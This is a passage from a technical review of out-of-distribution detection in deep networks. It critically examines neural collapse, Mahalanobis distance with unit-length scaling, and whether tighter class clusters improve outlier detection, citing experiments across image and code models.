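The frozen teacher detected out-of-domain images almost perfectly without training on any of the eight datasets, but it was poor at detecting withheld classes. Fine-tuning the same DINOv2 model with cross-entropy raised its FPR95 on out-of-domain images from 1.09% to 22.30% and lowered its FPR95 on withheld classes from 81.21% to 68.30%. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that label training can harm the detection of far outliers, because the model and its starting weights are the same. However, fine-tuning on a narrow set of images might have a similar effect with any objective, so the labels themselves may not be the cause.

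The two kinds of embedding also work well together. Yang and colleagues (2025) first measured nearest-neighbour distance in the frozen DINOv2 embedding and flagged any image beyond the 99th percentile of the training distances. They passed the remaining images to a detector that used the label-trained network. Averaged over ten datasets, this reduced the out-of-domain FPR95 of nearest-neighbour scoring from 25.8% to 2.5%, while the FPR95 for withheld classes hardly changed. On an eleventh dataset, of rocks, the out-of-domain FPR95 fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%, because a few odd training images, such as a photograph of a marble countertop, had raised the threshold. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%.

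Teacher guidance halved the Mahalanobis error on out-of-domain images, but this does not directly test the original argument. Step 1 subtracts the teacher's overall mean, which removes what all the training images have in common. The classifier therefore learns from the teacher to preserve differences among the images, but not that they are all, say, X-rays. Those differences happen to help with outliers too. Teacher guidance also changed the classifier's accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, but fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses.

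The results for supervised contrastive training are harder to interpret. In the 2025 experiments, which used the same training settings, the contrastive networks started from random weights, while the cross-entropy networks started from ImageNet weights. The two papers also report different Mahalanobis results for the contrastive networks. For colon tissue, the out-of-domain FPR95 is 57.1% in the earlier paper and 4.1% in the later one, although the nearest-neighbour results are almost identical, at 21.8% and 22.0%. How the researchers computed the Mahalanobis score may therefore matter as much as the training loss.

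### Does collapse predict failure?

If domain-sensitivity collapse causes detectors to fail, they should fail most often on the datasets where it is most severe. Yang and colleagues measure severity by dividing the effective rank by the number of classes, and they treat a ratio near 1 as severe. These are the out-of-domain FPR95 values for each dataset:

| Dataset | Training images | Effective rank ÷ classes | Cross-entropy, nearest neighbours | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | Contrastive, Mahalanobis | Teacher-guided, Mahalanobis |
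|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 46,650 | 0.86 | 13.3% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Clothing | 31,500 | 0.88 | 14.9% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Food | 50,250 | 0.97 | 62.8% | 52.2% | 89.9% | 35.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 108,060 | 1.06 | 31.5% | 3.7% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 2,307 | 1.13 | 33.9% | 30.2% | 75.1% | 31.7% |
| Satellite images | 14,625 | 1.15 | 31.4% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 1.8% |
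| Waste | 2,310 | 13.2 | 31.8% | 14.5% | 6.1% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 1,245 | 61.6 | 60.4% | 46.5% | 72.0% | 33.9% |

The Mahalanobis columns average 22.5%, 33.5% and 15.6%, which differ somewhat from the paper's summary figures but rank the three training methods in the same order. Contrastive training was much worse than cross-entropy on only food, yoga poses and rocks. It was better on both kinds of tissue and on waste.

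More severe collapse does not predict more errors across these datasets. The collapse on kidney tissue counts as severe, yet Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged only 3.7% of ID images there. Rocks have the mildest collapse and the second-highest error. The rank correlation between the ratio and the Mahalanobis error is 0.43, so less collapse went with slightly more errors. Eight datasets are too few to establish such a trend, and some are harder than others. Photographs of food and rocks, for instance, probably resemble the scenes and textures among the outliers more than microscope images do.

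The explanation for mild collapse is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the visual variety within each class of rocks and waste. But the three smallest datasets, rocks, waste and yoga poses, also have the largest shares of within-class variance in their embeddings, between 0.65 and 0.90. Every network trained for 300 passes in batches of 256 images, or about 55,000 updates for colon tissue and 1,500 for rocks. Training on rocks may have stopped long before the embeddings could collapse.

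Comparisons within a dataset support the theory better. Teacher guidance raised the average effective rank on seven of the eight datasets, and the Mahalanobis error fell on six of those seven. The exception was yoga poses, where the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0 but the error hardly changed. On the eighth dataset, waste, the effective rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9 and the error rose slightly.

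The theory's central assumption is that outliers, like ID inputs, have little energy in the residual directions. Yang and colleagues measured this energy in the cross-entropy networks and found that the average was higher for outliers than for ID inputs in 38 of the 40 combinations of dataset and withheld classes. They present this as confirmation that outliers and ID inputs differ in the residual directions, but it also means that training had not erased the difference. They don't report how much more energy the outliers had, so both amounts could still be small enough for the theorem to apply.

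Results from the kidney-tissue network suggest that a small amount of remaining variation can be enough to detect outliers. The network's embeddings had collapsed, with 99.5% of their variance in the 64 highest-variance directions. Yet on the same embeddings, Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to low-variance directions, wrongly flagged far fewer ID images than nearest-neighbour distance. Training had evidently left enough information to detect most of the outliers, in a form that Mahalanobis distance could use much better than nearest-neighbour distance.

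## The view that feature scale and spread decide the result

On the kidney-tissue network, two distance rules gave very different error rates from the same embeddings. A single rule can also work well on one model and badly on another that classifies about as accurately. A third view is therefore that detection depends on whether the embeddings fit the rule's assumptions. A model may separate outliers from its training data and still do badly with Mahalanobis distance, because its embeddings vary too much in length or its classes are unequally spread out.

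Müller and Hein's main example is a pair of transformers, both pretrained on the larger dataset ImageNet-21K. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and a ViT-B 84.5%. Yet on the NINCO outliers, Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the ViT-B. This section uses the common form of FPR95, so these percentages are the shares of outliers that the detector accepts.

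### Why short embeddings pass as normal

If each class were Gaussian, as Mahalanobis distance assumes, its embeddings would all have nearly the same length when there are many features. For example, with 1,000 uncorrelated features of mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length is 31.6, and 95% of lengths are between 30.2 and 33.0.

Müller and Hein drew random samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's embeddings and found that the samples varied little in length. The real training embeddings varied much more in length, both between classes and within them, with many more extreme values. For the ViT-B, the embedding lengths roughly matched what the Gaussian model predicts.

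The researchers also compared each class's covariance Σ_c with the shared covariance Σ. After whitening, the shared variance is 1 in every direction. The relative error for class c along a unit vector u is then

uᵀA_c u, where A_c = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_c − Σ)Σ^(−1/2)

The average squared error over all directions and classes was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT-B. The square roots give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which was about 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for the ViT-B.

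Differences in length can produce such differences in spread. Suppose two equally common classes have embeddings of length 2 and length 10. On one feature, both classes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of a tenth of their length, so 0.2 and 1. Averaging their variances, 0.04 and 1, gives a shared standard deviation of 0.72. An outlier of length 2 near the first class has a value of 1 on this feature, which is 5 standard deviations from the mean for that class but only 1.4 under the shared covariance. A member of the second class with a value of 2 is 2 standard deviations from the mean for its class but 2.8 under the shared covariance. The rule therefore ranks this ordinary input as more unusual than the outlier. Dividing every embedding by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the outlier 5 standard deviations from the mean and the ordinary input 2.

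To test the effect of embedding length directly, Müller and Hein multiplied SwinV2-B's embeddings of the NINCO images by a factor α and left the ImageNet embeddings unchanged. At α = 2, the detector flagged every outlier. It flagged none at α = 0.5, or even at α = 0, when all the outlier embeddings were at the origin.

The number of dimensions can explain why the origin passes as normal. Write an outlier as z = μ_c + e, and suppose that e is at right angles to μ_c after whitening. The squared Mahalanobis distance between αz and the class mean is then

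(1 − α)²M + α²E, where M = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c and E = eᵀΣ⁻¹e

With 1,000 features, an ordinary input has a squared distance of about 1,000, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 1,075. If M is 400 and E is 1,200, the detector flags the original outlier. Doubling the outlier's length raises its score to 400 + 4,800 = 5,200. Halving the length lowers the score to 100 + 300 = 400, which is well below the threshold and equal to the score at the origin. Most of an ordinary input's distance comes from small deviations along hundreds of directions, and a very short embedding lacks them.

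Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short embedding vectors. This helps to explain the earlier finding that Mahalanobis distance missed synthetic images that look nothing like photographs.

### Scaling every embedding to unit length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the score. In tests with the five standard outlier sets, it lowered the average FPR95 for 41 of 44 public ImageNet models.

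| Model | NINCO, raw | NINCO, unit length | Five sets, raw | Five sets, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 30.3% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" fine-tuning | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B, "augreg2" fine-tuning | 69.8% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary classifier | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
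| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 98.3% | 59.6% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The ViT-B from the opening comparison is the one labelled "augreg", after the image augmentation and regularisation used to train it. Its feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian model, and scaling the features made its results slightly worse.

The nearest-neighbour rule also uses unit-length embeddings, but its average FPR95 on the same models and outliers was 48.9%, so unit length alone does not explain the low average. Rescaling each direction by its variance therefore helps once differences in length no longer distort the covariance.

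Scaling also fixed the failures on synthetic images. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of these images and counted a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of a set. Raw Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 sets with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a ViT that started from CLIP. Mahalanobis++ failed on none with either model.

Some evidence supports the proposed explanation for why the fix works. In SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the mismatch between class covariances from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. The 5% of ImageNet test images that the detector flagged came from 634 classes before scaling and 728 after. Flagging images at random would reach about 920 of the thousand classes, so the detector was still more likely to flag images from some classes than from others.

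However, a poor fit does not by itself predict poor detection. Across the 11 models for which Müller and Hein report the covariance mismatch, its rank correlation with FPR95 on NINCO is only 0.07. The ConvNeXtV2-B in the table has a mismatch of 0.23, almost as large as SwinV2-B's, yet raw Mahalanobis distance accepts only 30.3% of NINCO outliers. Another ViT-B has a smaller mismatch, 0.12, but an FPR95 of 56.2%. How much scaling reduced the mismatch is more informative. Its rank correlation with the improvement in FPR95 is 0.45, but 11 models are too few to establish a trend.

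A later method, *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026), applies the same unit-length scaling to the embeddings from several selected layers, joins them into one long vector, and computes a single Mahalanobis distance with a shrunken covariance. This is meant to recover information that the last layer has compressed away. Some of the paper's "near-OOD" tests use corrupted or redrawn ImageNet images, which still show the training classes and so count as ID under the definition that Zhang and colleagues use.

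### Choosing how much of the length to keep

Unit length is one point on a continuous scale. Janiak and colleagues replace each embedding z with

z/‖z‖^β

This leaves the embedding's direction unchanged and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). Two embeddings with lengths of 4 and 16 keep those lengths at β = 0, have lengths of 2 and 4 at β = 0.5, and both have length 1 at β = 1. A negative β increases the difference, giving lengths of 16 and 256 at β = −1. A β above 1 reverses the order, so the longer embedding becomes the shorter one. Only the ratios between lengths matter, because multiplying all embeddings by the same number does not affect Mahalanobis distance.

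The best β varied widely between models and between outlier sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues use two properties of the ID embeddings to choose β without seeing outliers.

Local intrinsic dimension, m, measures how many directions the data occupy within a small neighbourhood. If r_j is the distance from an embedding to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

m = −1 / [average over j = 1, …, k of log(r_j/r_k)]

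The researchers set k = 50 and average m over the dataset. The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbours if the data fill a plane, and eight times as many if they fill a three-dimensional region.

The spectral slope, s, describes how unevenly the within-class variance is distributed. It is the slope of a line fitted to log λ_i against i, where λ_i is the i-th largest eigenvalue of the within-class scatter. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, s is about −0.01. With 768 features, the smallest eigenvalue is then about 1/2,200 of the largest.

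When Janiak and colleagues compared models without any scaling, those with a lower product m|s| tended to detect outliers better. They call the product a strong predictor of detection performance for plain Mahalanobis distance, the relative version, and a version that uses only the global Gaussian. They explain this by a trade-off in which data with few local dimensions need tight classes, while data with many can tolerate looser ones. That would explain why good models have similar products, but not why lower products are better.

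The procedure for choosing β makes this harder to interpret. It computes m|s| for a grid of β values from −2 to 2, averages the results at the two ends, and picks the β in between whose product is farthest from that average. For most models this selects a peak in the product, although the better models had low products. For others, including some ViTs, it selects a trough. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern across models need not hold for different scalings of one model. The chosen β can also change with the grid's range, because the average is taken at its two ends.

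Scaling with the chosen β is only slightly better than scaling to unit length. Across 21 models and five outlier sets, the average FPR95 was 40.4% for raw embeddings, 37.6% at unit length, and 37.2% with the chosen β. The chosen β did better than unit length on 13 models, the same on two, and worse on six. With the large transformer EVA02-L, it gave 40.2%, worse than unit length (37.8%) and no scaling (37.0%). On a smaller EVA02 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, the chosen β and unit length both gave 50.6%, while ViM, a detector that combines the logits with the part of the embedding outside its main directions, reached 32.9%.

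Absolute error rates are not comparable between these two studies. For an augreg ViT-B, Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy and a raw Mahalanobis FPR95 of 40.5% on NINCO, while Müller and Hein report 84.5% and 31.3%.

### Which directions make the score unstable

Janiak and colleagues also offer a mechanism. If δ is the difference between an embedding and its class mean, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits exactly into two factors:

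score = ‖δ‖² · W, where W = Σ over i of p_i/λ_i

Here p_i is the share of δ's squared length along eigenvector i. W is larger for deviations along low-variance directions, so ordinary inputs equally far from their class mean can get very different scores.

The researchers call the variance of the log score over ID inputs its instability, and approximate it with a formula based on m, s and the curvature of the spectrum. They measured the rank correlation between the formula and the actual instability within each model as β changed. The median correlation was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so the formula worked much better for some models than for others. They also fitted three coefficients separately for each model, which makes even this moderate agreement easier to reach. Because instability is measured only on ID inputs, it doesn't show where outliers land.

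Tests on individual eigenvectors also suggest that a larger gap between average outlier and ID scores doesn't ensure better detection, because the spread of the scores matters too. A gap of 4 is useful if ID scores vary by 1, but almost useless if they vary by 45. Janiak and colleagues measured the gap along each eigenvector by subtracting the average ID contribution to the score from the average outlier contribution. BEiTv2, a transformer, had larger gaps along many directions when fine-tuned on ImageNet than when fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, yet its FPR95 was no better.

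Tests that used only some of the eigenvectors showed that the most useful directions also differ between models. Some models came close to their best error rate only when most of the spectrum was kept. A rule that always discards one end of the spectrum would therefore help some of these models and harm others.

### When length is evidence

Scaling embeddings to unit length removes any information in their length. If a typical ID embedding is (10, 0) and an outlier is (1, 0), both become (1, 0), and no rule can distinguish them.

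Scaling seems to remove a signal of this kind from the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table. It lowered the model's Mahalanobis FPR95 on near outliers from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far outliers from 32.2% to 43.0%. Length apparently interfered with detecting outliers that resemble ImageNet's classes but helped detect those that do not.

In a classifier, an embedding's length is related to confidence. The logit of class k is ‖w_k‖‖z‖ times the cosine of the angle between w_k and z, plus a bias, so lengthening an embedding that already points towards the correct class tends to raise that class's probability. This suggests that outliers might have shorter embeddings, and Sun and colleagues found that they did in their networks. In many public ImageNet models, however, Müller and Hein found that NINCO images often had longer embeddings than ImageNet's own images, while noise images had shorter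 ones. A detector that flags only short embeddings would miss many of those NINCO images.

Length is more dependable when the training objective ties it to how clear an image is. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, analyse encoders that learn without labels by giving similar embeddings to different crops of the same image. A second term in the loss, which they call PolarReg, keeps the overall distribution of lengths fixed. If all crops of image i have length ρ_i, the first term is proportional to

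Σ over i of ρ_i² D_i

where D_i measures how much the directions of the crops disagree. Suppose two images have disagreements of 1 and 4, and the available lengths are 10 and 20. Giving the greater length to the first image costs 400 + 400 = 800, and giving it to the second costs 100 + 1,600 = 1,700. Training therefore favours short embeddings for images whose crops disagree, such as those with a small or partly hidden object.

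They trained a ViT-B this way on ImageNet and used embedding length alone as the detection score. The AUROC was 0.80 for galaxies, 0.82 for chest X-rays, 0.95 for retina scans and 0.99 for ImageNet photographs reduced to coarse blocks. It was only 0.50, or chance, for slightly blurred ImageNet photographs, probably because training had made the encoder insensitive to mild blur. If the lengths follow their target distribution, the threshold can be calculated before training. For embeddings of 256 numbers, rejecting lengths below about 14.8 should flag 5% of ID images.

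These tests cover corrupted images and distant domains, but not unseen classes of everyday objects. Short embeddings also occur among ordinary ImageNet images. A linear probe correctly classified 76.7% of all validation images, but 91.8% of the 10% with the longest embeddings. A short embedding may therefore mean either that an image is an outlier or that it is hard to recognize.

### Comparing detectors across training regimes

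More broadly, if this view is right, the best detector should change with the geometry of the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with 22 detectors on four datasets of small images. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, in three ways that differ in the loss and in how the network estimates its confidence, and also fine-tuned a ViT.

On VGG-13, scores based on logits did best on near outliers, while scores that compare the embedding with class prototypes or decision boundaries did relatively better on farther ones. On the ViT, the leaders in every outlier group included scores that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct the embedding. Scaling embeddings to unit length improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons and 61% of the ViT ones, but rarely made it one of the leading detectors. On ImageNet models, by contrast, Mahalanobis++,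 which uses this scaling, was the single best detector in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the raw distance.

To connect these rankings with geometry, the researchers measured neural collapse in each network in eight ways. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar measurements also ranked the detectors similarly. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the type of training, and from 0.32 to 0.59 after they controlled for performance on ID images.

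They also used the VGG-13 results to train a predictor that recommends about eight of the 22 detectors for a new network, based only on the network's collapse measures. The next table shows the gap between the best recommended detector and the best available one for ResNet-18 networks, measured in AUGRC, an error measure for rankings.

| Outliers | Recommended list | Random list of equal size | Best single fixed detector |
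|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The random list is the fairer comparison, since the best of eight detectors has an advantage over any single one. Against random lists, geometry helped only between closely related convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, random lists did about as well. A user must also know which detector on the list is best, and cannot check that without outliers.

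### Separating labels from everything else

None of these correlations isolates the effect of class labels, because public models also differ in architecture, training images and fine-tuning. Scaling experiments keep the network fixed, so they show that feature length affects the Mahalanobis score, but not what made the lengths vary.

The two ViT-B models in Müller and Hein's table allow a closer comparison. They share an architecture, a pretrained starting point and the ImageNet labels, and their accuracies are 84.5% and 85.1%. They were fine-tuned with different learning rates and image augmentations. Raw Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of NINCO outliers with the first model and 69.8% with the second, so training settings can more than double the error rate even when the labels stay the same. Scaling the features to unit length narrowed the gap from 38.5 to 10.2 points, so feature length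 accounts for most of the difference.

The apparent effect of labels can also depend on the scoring rule. Janiak and colleagues tested an EVA02 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, with and without further fine-tuning on ImageNet's own labels. The further fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 of plain Mahalanobis distance from 56.5% to 40.8%, but raised that of relative Mahalanobis distance from 36.7% to 40.3%. The ranking of the two ResNet-50 models also changes with the score. On the five outlier sets, the supervised contrastive model does far worse than the ordinary classifier when both use raw embeddings, but better when the embeddings are scaled to unit length.

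A good fit also doesn't require training with labels. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, had an average FPR95 of 33.8% with raw Mahalanobis distance, lower than 17 of the other 20 models in the same study, nearly all of which had trained on class labels. However, the detector still needed ImageNet's labels to compute the class means and the covariance, and DINOv2 was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

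## Do tighter class clusters give better detection?

The three views predict different effects of more compact classes on detection. If training with labels separates outliers from the classes, more compact classes leave wider gaps, which should improve detection. If it removes the information that distinguishes outliers, the same training also pulls outliers towards the classes, which should worsen detection, especially for far outliers and narrow training sets. If feature scale and spread determine the result, compactness alone should be a poor predictor of detection, because its effect depends on the scoring rule.

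Tighter class clusters don't always give better detection, because training can move outliers too. Suppose ID embeddings typically lie 1 from their class mean and an outlier lies 4 away. If training halves the ID distances but moves the outlier to 1, the outlier goes from four times as far out as a typical ID embedding to only twice as far, which makes it harder to detect.

### Four losses on one network

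Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and with three other losses, five times each, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200:

- Prototype loss applies a softmax to the squared distances between an embedding and one learned prototype per class. It adds a small penalty on the distance to the correct prototype.
- Triplet loss compares an image with one from its own class and one from another class. It equals max(0, d_same − d_other + 1), where both distances are squared.
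- Average-precision loss ranks the images by their score for each class and penalises images of other classes that rank above its members.

For each loss, the table shows the detection score used and the average AUROC on the standard outlier sets. Entropy is high when the class probabilities are spread over several classes.

| Loss | Detection score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
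|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Entropy | 0.882 | 0.910 | 0.809 | 0.805 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Prototype | Entropy (CIFAR-10) or top-class probability | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| Triplet | Distance to nearest training embedding | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.770 | 0.805 | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| Average precision | Entropy | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.793 | 0.777 | 0.825 | 0.905 |

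Triplet loss was the best of the four on CIFAR-10's near outliers and by far the worst on ImageNet-200's. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 was also low, at 68.1% compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes. The drop in AUROC may therefore have occurred because the network had not learned the classes well. Triplet loss also does not require tight classes, because it is zero once the other class is farther away by the required margin.

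Prototype loss is closer to a test of compactness because it penalises spread directly. It did worse than cross-entropy on near outliers on all three datasets, and the gap was clearly larger than the variation between runs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

But its detection score could not use any empty space around the classes. Suppose two prototypes are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the probability of each class is proportional to exp(−0.1 × squared distance), where 0.1 is the constant the researchers used. An embedding exactly on the first prototype has squared distances of 0 and 100. An outlier at (0, 100) has squared distances of 10,000 and 10,100. The difference is 100 in both cases, so both get a probability of 0.99995 for the first class, even though a distance rule would flag the outlier.

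Genç and colleagues acknowledge that their study compares pairs of loss and score, because each loss came with its own score. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of geometry, and they examined how compact the classes were only in two-dimensional plots.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, kept the scoring method fixed and switched only a compactness penalty on and off. The penalty, called center loss, is the squared distance between an embedding and the centre of its class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5 but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937.

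This is weak evidence, because Ray trained the version without the penalty only once. Five runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the difference. The detector also included a small network trained on house numbers and random noise, which were two of the three kinds of outlier in the test. The third kind, images from 50 CIFAR-100 classes, is more informative. On those images, the AUROC was 0.896 with the penalty and 0.908 without it, a gap about three times the standard deviation for that set.

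### Varying collapse within a network

Harun and colleagues tried to produce weak and strong neural collapse in different layers of the same network. They trained five networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with an encoder, a two-layer projector and a linear head. In the encoder, an extra loss pushes every embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch:

extra loss = −average of log(distance to the nearest other embedding)

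If a class shrank to a point, these distances would approach zero and the loss would grow without limit. The projector instead encourages the classes to collapse, because its weights are fixed in a regular simplex and its output always has length 1.

The researchers measured collapse with the same ratio as Papyan and colleagues. With 100 classes, it is roughly the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, averaged over the 99 directions of the class subspace. A lower value means stronger collapse.

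For detection, they computed the energy score, which is the logarithm of an image's summed exponentiated logits, and accepted the image if the score was high enough. They tested this on eight outlier sets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and NINCO. They also measured transfer by training a linear probe to recognise the classes within each outlier set, such as the species of flower. Each cell below gives the encoder's value first and the projector's second. FPR95 is in its common form.

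| Network | Within-class ÷ between-class variance | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 → 0.39 | 87.6% → 65.1% | 41.9% → 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 → 0.34 | 86.2% → 69.7% | 47.7% → 63.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.74 → 0.25 | 85.1% → 70.5% | 50.7% → 61.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 → 2.75 | 90.9% → 83.2% | 52.6% → 63.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1.61 → 0.82 | 91.4% → 82.1% | 51.1% → 62.6% |

In all five networks, the more collapsed layer was better at detecting outliers and worse at telling their classes apart. The same pattern held across the layers of VGG17, where stronger collapse went with fewer detection errors (a correlation of 0.77) and more transfer errors (0.60). The transfer results support the claim that collapse discards information about unfamiliar images, but the detection results show that a network can lose this information and still get better at recognising such images as unfamiliar.

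Other researchers think collapse severely harms detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) calls the compression it causes "the very root of the model's blindness to simple geometric structures". Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that representations close to collapse make outliers harder to separate, while Harun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that collapse makes them easier to separate.

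Harun and colleagues' results contradict the claim that more collapse always harms detection, but their experiments did not include complete collapse. Even in the most collapsed projector, within-class variance was about a quarter of between-class variance. Their training images were varied, and their outliers were mostly photographs of objects rather than simple patterns.

Nor is it certain that collapse caused the improvement. The projector differs from the encoder in other ways, for instance in being the layer that feeds the network's own head. Comparing the same layer across versions of VGG17 avoids this problem, and there the pattern disappears:

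| Version of VGG17's projector | Within-class ÷ between-class variance | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Standard | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trainable weights | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Output not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.30, so stronger collapse went with slightly more errors, but five versions are too few to establish a trend. In ViT-Tiny, FPR95 was 90.2% with an ordinary network and 83.2% with the complete method, which had slightly weaker collapse. All these figures use the energy score, which depends on the logits, so we can't tell from them how a distance rule would perform.

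### Why attraction to a class need not improve the ranking

Pulling embeddings towards class centres, where ID inputs belong, may not improve detection. Wang and Xiao (2026) explain why in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. AUROC depends on how ID inputs rank relative to outliers, and attraction can move both.

Suppose a detector scores each input by its similarity to the closest class, and an ID input has a similarity of 0.6 and an outlier 0.5. The pair is in the right order. If attraction raises the ID input to 0.7 and the outlier to 0.8, both are closer to a class, but the order is now wrong. Wang and Xiao call this a spoiled pair, and a pair that changes from the wrong order to the right one a corrected pair. Leaving ties aside,

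change in AUROC = share of corrected pairs − share of spoiled pairs

For a small change of size η, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch. If r is the rate at which an input's score rises, then under some smoothness conditions

change in AUROC ≈ η · p(0) · average of (r_ID − r_outlier) over pairs with equal scores

where p(0) is the density of pairs at a score difference of zero. The average over all pairs can have the opposite sign, because it includes many pairs too far apart to switch.

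Wang and Xiao tested attraction on trained networks by moving each test embedding towards stored training embeddings of its most similar class. They chose the number of steps on ImageNet, where the AUROC on held-out images rose from 0.718 to 0.729. With the same rule, it fell from 0.894 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10, from 0.843 to 0.838 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.881 to 0.875 on ImageNet-200. In one CIFAR-10 run, attraction corrected 0.57% of pairs and spoiled 2.17%. Drift towards the wrong class did not cause the losses, since none of the 20,205 paths they tracked on the three datasets where AUROC fell switched to another class.

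In a separate test, they pushed embeddings slightly away from the closest class mean. On average, outliers lost more similarity than ID inputs, which should improve detection, but AUROC fell very slightly on the same three datasets. Among the 5% of ID-outlier pairs with the closest scores, ID inputs lost more on average. The sign of the difference within this group matched the sign of the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs, including those on ImageNet.

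These experiments changed embeddings after training, so they do not show how a compactness loss affects an encoder. But the rule for corrected and spoiled pairs relies only on counting, so it also applies to two networks trained with different losses.

### Fine-tuning on vulnerable code

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, compared an encoder before and after label training on a task outside image classification. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on program code, to distinguish vulnerable C and C++ functions from their patched versions, using either cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy plus a supervised contrastive loss.

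The outliers were functions from unseen software projects, functions with vulnerabilities disclosed later, and functions whose fixes followed an unseen pattern. All of them still belonged to one of the two known classes, so they would count as ID under the OpenOOD definition. Features that separate the two classes don't necessarily show where a function came from.

Ievtushenko and colleagues whitened the embeddings and scored each function by its cosine distance to the closest training example. The best average AUROC was 0.739 with the raw encoder and 0.735 with a fine-tuned one. They conclude that fine-tuning improves the decision boundary but degrades the wider geometry of the embeddings.

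A difference of 0.004 is too small to support that conclusion, since the test set contained only 1,690 functions. Contrastive fine-tuning also classified only 61.4% of test functions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so it can hardly have formed two well-separated clusters. The result does show that training with labels brought no visible benefit for this kind of outlier.

The choice of layer and scoring rule made a larger difference. The best AUROC was 0.739 at the third of twelve layers and 0.708 at the last. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the decline to fine-tuning, but these figures are for the best setting at each layer and don't separate the raw encoders from the fine-tuned ones. Whitening raised the best AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739. Averaging over the 100 nearest neighbours instead of using only the closest lowered it to 0.598.

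### Conditions that could reconcile the results

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and tested four groups of outliers. The group of outliers explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The combination of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than the model or the detector alone. Without the near outliers, which were hard for every detector, the combination's share rose to 33%. A result for one loss and one score may therefore not carry over to another score.

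Krumpl and colleagues also found that strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, compressed the embeddings and made ID inputs and outliers overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that rely on the network's outputs and was more stable for those based on distances or other feature statistics.

The conflicting results are compatible if the effect of compactness depends on four conditions:

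- **Kind of outlier.** With CIFAR-100 as the training set, methods that shape the classes detected house numbers, textures and scenes better, but CIFAR-10 objects worse.
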